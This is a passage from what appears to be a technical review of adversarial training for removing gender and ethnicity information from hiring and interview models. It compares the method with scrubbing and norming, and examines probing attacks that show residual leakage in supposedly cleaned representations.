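With the original biographies, the adversary raised the selection ratio and narrowed the recall gap for all nine encoders. With RoBERTa, the number of the 51 top women on the shortlist rose from 18 to 35, while the number of the 49 top men stayed at 44. Still, no model reached a selection ratio of 0.8, and the highest was 0.695, for GloVe.

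All nine adversarial models had errors below 0.05, which suggests that they were still using gender. The three with the lowest errors, between 0.030 and 0.034, also had the lowest selection ratios. Peña and colleagues' BERT model, with a fixed λ and no limit on error, had a selection ratio of 0.85 for a shortlist of 500, which would be about 0.79 for a shortlist of 100 if the scores follow bell curves. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys' BERT model reached only 0.35. A stronger adversary was therefore probably possible, but the selection rule may have excluded it.

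Scrubbing alone produced more balanced shortlists than the adversary alone for every encoder. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training should complement scrubbing, not replace it. This is sensible, since scrubbing takes little effort and is easy to check. But their comparison may understate what an adversary can do on unscrubbed text, because the 30% limit restricted the adversary.

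Combining an adversary with scrubbed biographies had no clear effect on fairness. The recall gap narrowed for five encoders and widened for four. For RoBERTa, it nearly doubled, from 0.129 to 0.250.

That increase comes from very few people. Judging from the recall figures, the true top 100 contained 49 men and 51 women, so one person changes a group's recall by about two percentage points. With the adversary, the RoBERTa model found four more of the top men and two fewer of the top women. With groups this small, the margin of error on a single recall gap is about ±16 points. The selection ratios are also noisy, since 100 names drawn at random from a balanced pool would fail the four-fifths test about one time in four. These results cannot show which encoder is fairest after scrubbing.

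An earlier study, *What's in a Name?* (2019), supports the same conclusion. It penalized correlation between a classifier's predictions and people's names during training. On the original biographies, this reduced a summary measure of the gender gap in recall across occupations from 0.173 to 0.165. The reduction was even smaller on scrubbed biographies because, according to the study, scrubbing had already removed most of the gender information.

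### Was the comparison fair to the ordinary models?

Adding an adversary lowered the average error against biased scores from 0.057 to 0.039 on the original biographies. Removing gender should have raised the error, because gender helps to predict biased scores. The search could also have set λ close to zero, which would have given an ordinary model. The models without an adversary must therefore have been poorly tuned.

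The selection procedure may explain some of the adversary's apparent gain in recall by weakening the baseline. A model without an adversary has no setting that acts specifically on gender, so the search can lower its KL divergence only through general settings, such as stronger dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or fewer passes through the data. These can make the scores less accurate for everyone. The improvement in balance on the original biographies is harder to explain this way, because it is large and appears for every encoder.

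It is also unclear whether the biographies gave these models any information about merit. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys list the sector's "suitability" value among the structured features in the dataset. If their models received this value as an input, the biographies added no information about merit, and the best solution would have been to leave them out, as with the photographs. Peña and colleagues gave their models only the seven CV fields and the biography, so their experiment is a clearer test of whether an adversary can separate merit from gender.

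### Removing names or places as well

In *PBa-LLM*, Mancera, Morales and colleagues (2025) combined the Madrid group's adversarial method with automatic removal of names or locations. They tried six tools for finding these words, including three versions of GPT. Removing the words did not noticeably reduce how well the models identified a candidate's sector. The combined method appeared to solve the fairness problem, as men made up between 50.6% and 51% of the shortlist in every case.

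These shortlist figures are doubtful, however. The paper describes a shortlist of 100, which can only produce whole percentages, but it reports shares such as 50.75%. For the adversarial method without any word removal, it reports that men made up 48.6% of the shortlist with BERT and 47.8% with RoBERTa. Peña and colleagues reported the same shares for models trained on merit scores, while their own adversarial models gave men 54.2% and 54.6%. Until these discrepancies are explained, the experiment is weak evidence that removing names or places improves on the adversarial method alone.

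### Gender in the finished representation

Neither Peña and colleagues (2025) nor Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys report probing the representation after adversarial training. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used gender classifiers to test the biographies before the adversary had acted on them. Peña's group had published probes of the fused representation in 2023, but relied on plots in 2025.

Peña and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the 300-number representations from three BERT models on flat maps, where candidates with similar representations appear close together. For the merit-trained model, candidates clustered by job sector, with men and women mixed. For the model trained on biased scores, the sectors were jumbled and most candidates fell into two regions, one for each gender. With the adversary, the sector clusters returned, but men and women were still visibly separate within each cluster.

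The technique does not use gender labels, so the separation must come from the representation. A suitable probe would probably predict gender well above chance, even though the shortlist passes the four-fifths test. Peña and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary did not remove gender completely.

The plots do not show why it failed. With λ at only 0.1, the adversarial loss may have had too little weight to make the encoder discard information that helped it predict the biased scores. Alternatively, the adversary, which had a single hidden layer of 20 units, may have been too weak to detect the pattern. A larger λ would help in the first case, but the second would require a stronger adversary. Comparing the adversary's final accuracy with that of a newly trained, more powerful probe would help distinguish the two, and both research groups already had the necessary models and gender labels.

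## Experiments on real interviews and applications

Researchers studying real applicants have no merit scores to check a shortlist against. Instead, recorded interviews come with raters' opinions, and CVs come with past decisions, occupations or job seekers' stated interests. Many employers also don't know their applicants' ethnicity, so they have no labels to train an adversary, a problem that doesn't arise with synthetic data.

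### An adversary that looks for the face

Employers in France generally cannot collect ethnicity data. Hemamou, Guillon and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Judge Me by My Face*, therefore trained a video-interview model so that an adversary could not recover the candidate's face from its inner layers. The recording already contains the face, so training the adversary requires no gender or ethnicity labels. The method assumes that faces reveal gender and ethnicity, and that removing all trace of the face from the inner layers removes both. Hemamou came to the problem from industry. *HireNet* (Hemamou, Felhi and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier interview model, and three of its authors worked at EASYRECRUE, a video-interview company in Paris.

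Fabris and colleagues give formulas for two versions of the face adversary. Write zᵢ for the model's representation of candidate i's interview, and fᵢ for the numbers that a ready-made face-recognition network computes from the same candidate's face. In one version, the adversary d rebuilds the face numbers from the representation, with a loss of

(1/N) Σᵢ (d(zᵢ) − fᵢ)².

As with a gender adversary, the encoder is trained to raise this loss, which discourages it from encoding gender. Suppose, for example, that the face network outputs a single number, which averages +1 for men and −1 for women and has a standard deviation of 2 within each group. An adversary with no information has the lowest average squared error, 5, when it always predicts 0. An adversary that can infer gender from the representation predicts +1 for men and −1 for women, which cuts the error to 4. The encoder can therefore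 raise the adversary's loss by removing gender from the representation, even though training uses no gender labels.

The other version replaces rebuilding with recognition. The adversary compares the representation with several candidates' faces and has to pick the right one. If s measures similarity, the probability that it gives to the right face is

pᵢ = exp(s(zᵢ, fᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, fⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the faces in the comparison. (The survey prints the same index throughout the denominator, which must be a slip.) With a similarity of 2 for the right face and 0 for three others, p is 7.39/10.39, or 71%, against 25% by chance. Now suppose that the representation reveals only the candidate's gender, and that two of the four faces are women's. The adversary can rule out two faces, which raises its chance of picking the right one from 25% to 50%. Hiding gender takes that advantage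 away.

The encoder has less incentive to discard information about small groups. Knowing a candidate's group provides 1 bit of information if there are two equal groups, but only 0.47 bits on average if one of the two makes up 10% of the candidates. An encoder could therefore discard gender and still keep traces of a small minority's ethnicity.

According to Fabris and colleagues, both versions reduced leakage about as much as adversaries trained on actual gender and ethnicity labels. This is a good result for a method that uses no labels in training. The test for ethnicity was fairly strict because Hemamou and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell each ethnic group from all the others and reported the highest AUC. However, the survey gives no AUCs, so both methods may have brought leakage close to chance or left it well above.

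Models that used the video image started out very unfair, and the face adversary improved their selection ratio. It had little effect on the ratio for models that used wording or tone of voice, which were already closer to balance.

A face adversary penalises information only if it helps to identify a face. It doesn't penalise a speech impairment, or an accent that doesn't help to predict appearance, so a model could still mark candidates down for either. An employer without gender and ethnicity labels also can't check the result. Hemamou and colleagues could measure leakage because their test data included those labels. Fabris and colleagues warn that methods which do without sensitive data need continuous monitoring, but monitoring leakage or selection ratios requires those data for at least some candidates.

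### Hiding identity does not always hide gender

Vuagniaux, Dia and colleagues, in *Unified Adversarial Training for Bias Mitigation and Privacy Preservation*, used a related adversary outside hiring. It predicts which person a photograph shows, so it needs a name or number for each person but no labels for gender, age or ethnicity. They tested it on IMDb-Face, a collection of 285,946 photographs, using a main network trained to classify gender. A separate network then guessed people's ages from the main network's representation. With large training sets, its average error reached 19.5 years, higher than with an ordinary model's representation, which showed that the adversary had removed information about age without using age labels.

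With the largest training sets, however, the models with and without the adversary all still classified gender with about 96% accuracy. The network was meant to classify gender, so this is not a failure of the method, but it matters for hiring. An encoder can hide much of a person's identity and still keep gender when the task rewards gender information, as it does when interview scores are biased. A face adversary with a low λ might therefore remove many personal details but leave the gender information that drives the bias.

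Predicting identity directly also requires several samples of each person, because the adversary can't identify people who are missing from its training data, but most applicants record only one interview. The face adversary avoids this problem by comparing embeddings from a network pretrained on other faces.

Another label-free approach, *MAG-BERT-ARL for Fair Automated Video Interview Assessment* by Putra, Azizah and colleagues, combines a language-and-video model with adversarially reweighted learning. The adversary gives more weight to training examples that the model predicts badly. This can help a group for which the model is inaccurate, but it does not remove information from the representation.

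### Names instead of faces

A CV has no face, but it has a name. *What's in a Name?*, the 2019 study by Romanov and colleagues, used names in place of gender and ethnicity labels when training a model to predict people's occupations from their biographies. Each name has an embedding, and names that appear in similar contexts have similar ones. The training penalty is the size of the covariance

average of (pᵢ − p̄)(nᵢ − n̄),

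where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to person i's true occupation, nᵢ is the name embedding, and the bars mark averages. If the model recognises male surgeons more confidently than female ones, pᵢ rises and falls with the parts of the embedding that distinguish male from female names, and the penalty grows. The finished model doesn't need the names.

Covariance detects only linear relationships, and the penalty applies to the prediction, so the hidden layers can still encode any information. The earlier comparison with scrubbing showed that the reduction in the gender gap on the original biographies was small.

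Hemamou and Coleman (2022), in *Delivering Fairness in Human Resources AI*, moved the penalty to the representation and replaced covariance with mutual information, which covers any kind of relationship. Mutual information is hard to estimate between two long lists of numbers, so they worked in two steps. They first trained a small network to compress each name embedding from 100 numbers to 12, so that another network could match each name to its biography. The compressed name should then keep only what names and biographies have in common, such as gender. They then froze this network and trained the occupation model to minimise its ordinary loss plus λ times the estimated mutual information between the representation and the compressed name.

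The experiment used about 380,000 real biographies from 28 occupations. A separate model classified each person as white or non-white based on their name. The table shows results for CLUB, the upper-bound estimator, applied to the uncompressed names. Recall is the share of people in each occupation whom the model classifies correctly, averaged with equal weight for each occupation. Each gap is the root mean square, across occupations, of the difference in recall between groups.

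| λ | Recall | Gender probe (AUC) | Ethnicity probe (AUC) | Gender gap | Ethnicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.5% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.133 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 68.9% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 61.1% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.086 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 53.7% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

An ordinary model had a gender gap of about 0.15, and setting λ = 1 reduced it by around 40%. Raising λ further continued to lower the gender probe's AUC but did not narrow the gap any more, and recall fell by another 15 points. A developer who judged the model by leakage alone would have accepted this loss of recall without getting fairer results.

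The ethnicity gap was small at the start and stayed small. Hemamou and Coleman suggest that the original model wasn't particularly biased by ethnicity. Chance could also account for part of the remaining gap, and removing more ethnicity information can't reduce that part. For an occupation with 400 test biographies, 100 of them by non-white people, random variation typically produces a difference in recall of about 5 points. For an occupation of average size in this test set, it produces about 2 points.

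Hemamou and Coleman compare their method with an ordinary model but not with an adversary trained on real labels, so it is unknown how much is lost by doing without labels. Their probes also found more gender information than their description implies. They describe gender removal as nearly perfect for models trained on FairCVdb's synthetic CVs, to which they added names generated to match each profile's gender and ethnicity, but the lowest gender AUC in their results on these CVs is 0.675, where 0.5 is chance.

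Names are also imperfect labels. The name embeddings lack some names, and people change their names. Two people with similar names can have very different backgrounds. A name may also reveal age or social class. The penalty would then act on those as well, which some employers would welcome.

### Job recommendations from 900,000 Dutch CVs

The largest of these experiments concerns recommendations to job seekers rather than employers' rankings of candidates. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022) used 12 million vacancies and 904,576 CVs from DPG Recruitment in the Netherlands. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the first name, leaving out ambiguous names, and then removed the names. The CVs also had no addresses or contact details.

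Rus and colleagues represented each text by the average of its words' embeddings, a list of 300 numbers. A three-layer network converted this list into a new list of 300. From the new list, one network predicted which of 21 industries the job seeker had expressed interest in, and another, the adversary, predicted gender. Both losses had a weight of 1. Because adversarial training can be unstable, they averaged the results of five complete runs.

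For comparison, they replaced gendered words, such as "she" and "woman", with neutral ones and retrained the word embeddings. Finally, they matched 10,000 CVs to the most similar of 23,501 vacancies and compared the hourly pay of the jobs recommended to men and women.

| | Original | Gendered words replaced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classifier (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Industry prediction, accuracy | 90% | 90% | 89% |
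| Industry prediction, recall | 37% | 38% | 21% |
| Average pay, women's matches | €25.28 | €25.19 | €27.06 |
| Average pay, men's matches | €26.09 | €26.14 | €27.15 |
| Gap in average pay | €0.81 | €0.95 | €0.09 |
| Gap in median pay | €0.22 | €0.67 | €0.33 |

Replacing gendered words removed almost no gender information. The list of replacements was short, with about half a dozen pairs in each language, but gender could still be predicted with an AUC of 0.93, which suggests that the information was spread across much of the CV. The adversary removed more of it, but the resulting AUC of 0.82 is still far above chance, so anyone with these representations could guess most job seekers' gender.

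The small fall in accuracy is misleading because job seekers chose only 2.3 of the 21 industries on average, so a model that assigned nobody to any industry would be right 89% of the time. Recall is more informative. It fell from 37% to 21% overall, and from 45% to 9% for legal work. Rus and colleagues acknowledge that recommendation quality would probably suffer as well, but they had no data to measure it.

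Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because about 38% of the women and 10% of the men had chosen administrative work. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, if a model assigned equal shares of both groups to administration, its error rates for the two groups would add up to at least 28 points. These labels are the job seekers' own wishes, so it isn't obvious that a recommender should ignore the difference. The adversarial model barely reduced the gap in assignment rates for administration, from 26.7 points to 26.0.

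Over all industries, this gap fell 21%, from 7.6 points to 6.0. But a model that assigns fewer people to industries will have smaller gaps even if it treats men and women as differently as before. Recall fell by more than 40%, which suggests that the model was assigning far fewer people, so the disparity may have grown in relative terms.

### Did the wage gap close?

The adversary reduced the gap in average pay from 81 cents an hour to 9 cents. Rus and colleagues convert this to a fall from €1,680 a year to €180, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.47). The adversary's training used no salary data, so it did not directly target the pay gap. Pay also rose for both groups.

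The median woman's match, however, paid 22 cents an hour less than the median man's before adversarial training and 33 cents less after it. The gap in average pay closed mainly because more women received matches at the top of the pay scale. The standard deviation of pay among women's matches rose from €9.43 to €10.14, slightly above the men's.

The pay gap can also narrow because the recommendations get worse. If a website matched every CV to a random vacancy, men and women would receive equally well-paid suggestions, but the suggestions would be useless. The fall in recall suggests that the matches became somewhat more random, but they were still far from completely random. With the adversarial representations, average pay for women still ranged from €24.39 in production to €30.66 in management.

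Comparing men and women who chose the same industry rules out industry choice as an innocent explanation for unequal pay. By this measure the adversary worked fairly well, narrowing the gap in 16 of 21 industries. In legal work, the gap fell from €3.90 an hour to €0.19. In automation and internet jobs, it reversed, from €0.24 in favour of men to €1.50 in favour of women. Rus and colleagues report €2,160 a year as both the average narrowing and the average widening, but their hourly figures imply a widening of only about €810.

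The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training can change who hears about well-paid jobs on a realistic scale. It provides little evidence about whether this made the recommendations worse, because nobody checked whether the new ones suited the people who received them.

### Balancing, deleting and norming interview data

In 2020, Yan, Huang and Soleymani tested an adversary and a simpler change to the interview data in models that judge personality from video. The simpler method balanced the training data by repeating examples until men and women were equally common at every score. Fabris and colleagues describe both methods but report no figures for either.

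Balancing the training data by gender at each score level only partly corrects biased scores. Suppose a training set has 48 men and 48 women, half of each group are strong candidates, and raters give a high score to all 24 strong men but only 12 of the 24 strong women. The developer includes each of the 12 highly rated women twice and repeats half of the 24 low-rated men, so that each gender has 24 entries with high scores and 36 with low scores. The score alone no longer predicts gender. But all the strong men still have high scores, compared with 24 of the 36 entries for strong women (67%, up from 50%). A model can therefore still improve its predictions by inferring gender, which adversarial training directly discourages.

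Yan and colleagues also measured whether the model's predictions carry more information about gender than the human ratings do:

I(prediction; gender) − I(rating; gender).

A positive value means the model amplifies a difference in the ratings, while zero means only that the model is no worse than the raters.

Booth and colleagues tested two methods on video interviews in 2021. One trains a classifier to predict gender from the interview features, deletes the feature the classifier relies on most, and repeats. According to Fabris and colleagues, this made gender harder to predict, but it improved the selection ratio only for models that had been very unfair. Like masking words, deleting features is easy to audit, but it also removes any information those features carried about merit, some of which an encoder can in principle keep.

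The other method, group norming, rescales each feature separately for men and women:

new value = (old value − group average) / group standard deviation.

Norming rescales each feature separately for men and women so that it has the same average and spread in both groups. It made gender harder to predict from the image and tone of voice but easier to predict from wording, and it hardly improved selection ratios. Gender may have become easier to predict from wording because verbal features are often counts, and most candidates have a count of zero for any given word. If men use a word 0.2 times on average with a standard deviation of 0.4, norming turns a man's zero into −0.5. If the women's figures are 0.3 and 0.5, a woman's zero becomes −0.6. A classifier can then distinguish men from women among candidates who never used the word, even though they all had the same value before norming.

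Unlike adversarial removal, norming also requires the gender of every new candidate. Fabris and colleagues recommend against norming because it has limited effect and its legality under US employment law is doubtful.

### Large gaps shrink and small ones barely move

Fabris and colleagues infer from three studies that removing gender or ethnicity information helps when a model's selections are very unequal, but makes no convincing difference when they are only slightly unequal. The studies tested the face adversary, the name-based method of Hemamou and Coleman, and Booth and colleagues' deletion of interview features.

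The pattern fits the theory. If past scores hardly depend on gender, a model gains little by inferring it, and an adversary has little to remove. In the worked example, with λ = 1 and past scores that favour men by one standard deviation of merit, the adversary raised the selection ratio from 0.30 to 0.53. If the scores favoured men by a fifth of a standard deviation, the ratio would rise from 0.79 to 0.89. The adversary removes about half of the bias in both cases, but the second improvement is much harder to detect, because the margin of error on a ratio near 0.8 is about ±0.15 with 1,000 test candidates and 300 places. Some of the studies may therefore have missed a modest benefit.

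Chance can also exaggerate the benefit for very unfair models. An unusually low selection ratio on one test set is probably partly due to chance, so the ratio will tend to rise after retraining, with or without an adversary. Retraining models several times without an adversary would show how much of the improvement to expect from retraining alone.

Models that use the video image produced the largest disparities in the studies by Yan, Booth and Hemamou and their colleagues. The most unfair models in the face-adversary experiment were therefore also the ones that used the face, which was the adversary's target. The result could mean that removal works best on large disparities, or that a face adversary works best on face data. The biographies help to separate these explanations, because the name-based penalty reduced the large gender gap but not the small ethnicity gap in the same text. But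 that difference may arise because names reveal gender more clearly than ethnicity.

This pattern is a reason for employers not to use an adversary as a precaution. A model with a small gap may lose accuracy without any measurable benefit, as the occupation model did at high values of λ. An adversary is easiest to justify when an audit has already found a large gap.

If the large gap comes from the video image, dropping the image is a simpler remedy. Fabris and colleagues find no solid basis for using video images in hiring. They doubt that face analysis would stay accurate or fair as conditions change, even if it had passed one evaluation. They urge particular caution about new systems said to infer motivation or personality from video.

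### Human ratings as the yardstick

Interview experiments measure a model's accuracy by its agreement with raters who saw the candidates. Jacques Junior, Lapedriza and colleagues (2020) re-examined the ratings behind First Impressions, a public collection of videos with crowd judgements of personality. The raters had compared videos in pairs, and their choices showed biases related to the gender, ethnicity, age and attractiveness they perceived. A model may therefore lose accuracy when the face is removed partly because it no longer matches the raters' reactions to the face.

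Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) apply the theory of psychological testing to the problem in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*. They define bias as systematic error that affects groups differently, so a difference in average scores is not bias if it reflects a real difference. They recommend training raters to use a common standard, choosing a diverse panel, checking how well the raters agree and excluding those with unreliable ratings. They believe the combined ratings can then serve as accurate scores.

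These steps reduce careless and eccentric judgements, but agreement between raters doesn't rule out a shared prejudice. If every rater marks down a foreign accent by the same amount, their scores will still agree. Excluding outliers could even remove the only rater who doesn't share the prejudice.

Occupation labels and stated interests avoid this problem, but the facts they record depend on who had the chance to become a surgeon or thought it worthwhile to look for technical work. A model that accurately predicts these labels and interests will reproduce the existing division of labour. They also do not show how well anyone would do a job.

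Unlike the studies above, *Behind the Screens* (2025) measures bias without removing it. It uses generative networks to change a protected attribute in a job applicant's image, voice or text, then tests whether an interview model's assessment changes. If it does, the model is responding to the alteration, whatever the applicant's merit. The test requires neither true scores nor access to the model's inner layers. However, the alteration must change only the protected attribute, because a generated face that also looks older or less friendly would confound the comparison.

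Random assignment can also isolate the effect of the image. In a field experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 job applicants to recorded audio interviews, recorded video interviews, live online interviews or a control group, and had professional recruiters assess the interviews. Comparing the gap between women's and men's ratings in the audio and video groups would show how much the format itself affects that gap.

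None of this shows who would have done the job best. Performance records would be better evidence, but employers have them only for the people they hired, and supervisors' ratings can be biased too.

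## Attacks on representations that were supposed to be clean

An adversary's accuracy during training gives only a lower bound on how much a representation leaks. Researchers test for further leakage by freezing the representation and training new classifiers to predict the protected attributes from it. These attacks have repeatedly recovered gender, race or other attributes that the original adversary could no longer predict.

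### Training a new probe

Researchers train a probe on the frozen representations of some people and measure its accuracy on those of others. They compare this accuracy with chance, with the adversary's final accuracy, and with the accuracy of a similar probe on a model trained without an adversary.

Reusing an existing classifier to test whether information has been removed can give the wrong answer. In *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy with Mutual Information-Based Image Attacks*, Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis slightly altered photographs to hide gender from a face-recognition network. With all but the smallest alterations, a gender classifier trained on the original photographs became much less accurate, but new classifiers did better when trained on the altered photographs than on the originals. The alterations may have added a pattern that the new classifiers could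 learn.

If past raters favoured men, a probe can predict gender partly from the ratings that the representation encodes. Testing on equal numbers of men and women at each rating removes this shortcut. The test pool must also be large. A probe accuracy of 56% is clearly above chance with 10,000 test cases, where the margin of error is about one percentage point, but could be due to chance with 100, where the margin is about ten.

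### What an adversary missed in tweets

Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg ran this test in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They used tweets because they knew of no suitable public hiring data. One model predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, with the correct answer taken from emojis they had deleted from the text. Another predicted whether the tweet had mentioned another user.

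Software inferred the race labels from the author's location and word choice, so the labels partly reflect dialect. Gender and age labels came from a separate collection covering 436 people. Each training set had at least 160,000 tweets and each test set had 10,000, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

The encoder was a small recurrent network. The adversary and the later probe had the same design, with one hidden layer of 300 units, and were trained on the same tweets. The table shows how far each one's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points.

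| Task and protected attribute | Probe, no adversary in training | Adversary at the end of training | New probe after adversarial training | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 14.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | −2.7 |
| Mention, race | 21.5 | 3.9 | 13.1 | +0.3 |
| Mention, gender | 10.1 | 0.5 | 8.5 | −1.9 |
| Mention, age | 9.4 | 0.4 | 7.3 | −2.2 |

Judging by the adversary, training had removed almost all the gender information. The new probe shows that it had removed only about a sixth.

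The probe probably did better because it could keep learning from fixed representations, while the adversary had to learn from ones that changed with every update to the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg also trained and tested probes within the original training set. These were still right 58–64% of the time, so the encoder had not fully hidden the attributes even in the tweets it trained on.

Rare words may explain some of the leakage. Tweets for which probes consistently identified the author's race tended to contain rarer words than tweets on which the probes did no better than chance. A rare word appears in few training steps, so the adversary has few chances to change how the encoder represents it. In a CV, the name of a women's college or a local sports club could persist in the representation for the same reason.

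### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units and found that larger ones did not consistently remove more information. For race in the sentiment model, none of the larger adversaries did better than the original. For gender, the largest worked best and cut the probe's margin over chance from 8.5 points to 5.4. For age, an adversary with 500 units reduced the margin to 4.3 points, but one with 5,000 units left it at 10.2, higher than with no adversary.

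Raising λ sometimes helped, but at λ = 5 the sentiment model did no better than guessing. Using five adversaries at once was more reliable, reducing the probe's lead to between 4.1 and 5.7 points for all three attributes. With ten adversaries, training on the main task failed. Periodically restarting the adversary or giving it more layers did not improve results further.

They also tested a case closer to biased hiring, in which the sentiment label was correlated with race. Without an adversary, the probe's lead was 23.5 points. One adversary reduced it to 10.6 and five reduced it to 8.6, but two left it at 20.8. With five adversaries, sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. A developer can't assume that a bigger adversary, or one that takes more compute, will work better, and has to probe each finished model.

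In *PASS*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues train several adversaries on face representations, updating one at a time. If all the adversaries were updated together, the encoder could change how it represents gender so that none of them detected it, and they would then all adapt to the new form. Updating one at a time leaves the others able to detect the old form. Dhar and colleagues also restart the adversaries periodically and train the encoder against whichever is currently strongest. They report less gender and skin-tone bias in face recognition than with earlier methods.

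Recent evidence suggests that using several adversaries is still unreliable. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested methods for removing demographic information from models that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. An ordinary model leaked this information with an AUC of 0.961. Three settings of an adversarial ensemble reduced the leakage AUC to between 0.521 and 0.771, while diagnostic AUC fell from 0.840 to 0.812–0.828. Only the strongest setting met the leakage target on the test data, but it had missed the target on the development data, so a developer following the target would have rejected it. Each experiment used a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

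### Probes of a different kind

A representation can hide information from one type of classifier but not from another. Peña and colleagues used SensitiveNets to hide which of six expressions a face showed. A support vector machine's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 16.7%, exactly chance. With that test alone, removal would have seemed complete, but a neural network was still right 59.6% of the time and a random forest 58.3%. On FairCVdb, the same three types of classifier gave similar accuracies for gender, which makes that finding more credible.

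*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) shows that a weak probe can make a removal method look more effective than it is. Xie and colleagues had tested their adversarial method on health records with logistic regression, a simpler classifier than their training adversary. Song and Shmatikov used a probe as complex as the adversary and predicted patients' age groups with 32.0% accuracy, almost the same as without any removal (32.5%). Always guessing the most common group would have been right 16% of the time.

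They also designed an attack for cases where a direct probe does poorly. The attacker trains an ordinary model on other people's data to predict the hidden attribute. A small network then learns to convert each protected representation into the representation the attacker's model would produce for the same person. Finally, a classifier predicts the attribute from the converted version.

The researchers tried this on a model that classified the gender of faces while an adversary removed information about race. Always guessing the most common racial group would have been right 42.5% of the time.

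| Test | Accuracy in predicting race |
|---|---|
| Probe, no adversary in training | 62.2% |
| Probe after adversarial training | 53.3% |
| Probe after conversion | 59.4% |

The conversion works only from the protected representation, so it can't add information about a particular face. The race information must have been there already, in a form the direct probe couldn't use. Conversion raised accuracy only from 53.3% to 54.3% against Moyer and colleagues' compression method, which uses no adversary. Compression discards information about the input generally, which leaves less to recover, but it also reduced the model's gender accuracy by two points compared with adversarial training.

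*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) describes another attack, which infers gender from the similarity between faces. It relies on the observation that when a face-recognition system finds two different people very similar, they usually have the same gender. The attacker runs a collection of faces of known gender through the privacy scheme and finds those most similar to the target's protected representation. The attacker then infers the target's gender by taking a vote among these faces or comparing their average similarity by gender.

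PE-MIU, one of the two schemes attacked, splits a face representation into blocks and shuffles them. This defeats most classifiers, which rely on each number keeping the same meaning. In one test on protected faces, the best ordinary classifier identified gender with 64% accuracy, while the similarity attack reached 91%, about the same as the best classifier on unprotected faces. The attack was less consistently successful against the other scheme, PFRNet. In one test it reached 73%, while an ordinary support vector machine reached 86%, so a similarity attack should supplement other probes.

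Osorio-Roig and colleagues mentioned SensitiveNets in their review of earlier work but did not attack it. It may be vulnerable to their attack because it is also trained to keep photographs of the same person close together. The attack may work less well on a ranking model trained only to predict scores, because that training does not require preserving resemblance.

The simplest precaution is to use at least one nonlinear probe. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* found that nonlinear probes recovered demographic information that linear probes missed in X-ray models.

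### When the attribute is entangled with the task

Even a strong probe may not distinguish a biased representation from a clean one if gender and the training scores are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even in conditions that seem to favour removal, where merit and gender are stored in separate features that each predict their own label perfectly.

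In one example, there are six equally large groups of candidates, and the model should classify anyone with merit above 0 as strong. One code uses merit alone, while the other adds 1 to merit for men and subtracts 1 for women.

| Candidates | Merit only | Merit and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly strong men | 3 | 4 |
| Clearly strong women | 3 | 2 |
| Borderline strong men | 1 | 2 |
| Borderline weak women | −1 | −2 |
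| Clearly weak men | −3 | −2 |
| Clearly weak women | −3 | −4 |

Both codes classify every candidate correctly, and the best possible adversary would guess gender correctly 67% of the time from either one. It could identify the gender of borderline candidates from the merit code, and the gender of candidates at the extremes from the other code.

However, the code that includes gender puts every candidate at least 2 points from the cut-off, instead of 1. Training that rewards a wide margin between classes will therefore favour this code. If an employer then used it to rank candidates, clearly strong women would rank below equally strong men and tie with borderline men. Neither the adversary's accuracy nor a later probe's would reveal the change.

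The proof assumes fixed input features, linear layers and a training loss that maximises the margin, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these restrictions. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using an adversary to remove information about negation words, which are common in contradictions. The model came to depend less on these words, but still used them. In two tasks on tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the model's dependence on the author's gender or race.

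They then applied adversarial training to a model that did not depend on negation words, which caused it to start using them. They recommend testing any removal method on a clean model to see whether the model stays clean. In hiring, a developer could approximate a clean model by training on candidates of only one gender, since such data contain no gender difference to learn.

Because of entanglement, trying to remove an attribute can also reduce accuracy on the main task. When Song and Shmatikov trained a model to predict a person's age from a tweet while hiding who wrote it, age accuracy fell from 76.2% to 58.0%. The probe's accuracy in picking the author from 151 people fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%. A writer's habits are evidence of both identity and age, so the encoder could not easily remove identity without losing information about age.

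### Inputs and people outside the adversary's reach

An adversary applied to one input does not remove information from the others, which may be why ethnicity information remained in the fused FairCVdb representation. Developers should therefore probe the fused representation as well as each branch.

An encoder may hide an attribute less well for people outside its training data. When Elazar and Goldberg applied their race probe to 166,000 new tweets, its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. An employer that tests only on past applicants could therefore underestimate leakage among future ones.

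A probe can also overstate how much information remains, because it can learn quirks of a particular sample. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, 2019) re-examined the models that detect mentions. It found that the probe performed poorly on new samples from the same source and on other kinds of text, as did a probe trained on a model without an adversary. In the gender and age data, one likely reason is that only 436 people wrote all the tweets, so a probe could have learned to recognise individual writers and link them to their gender.

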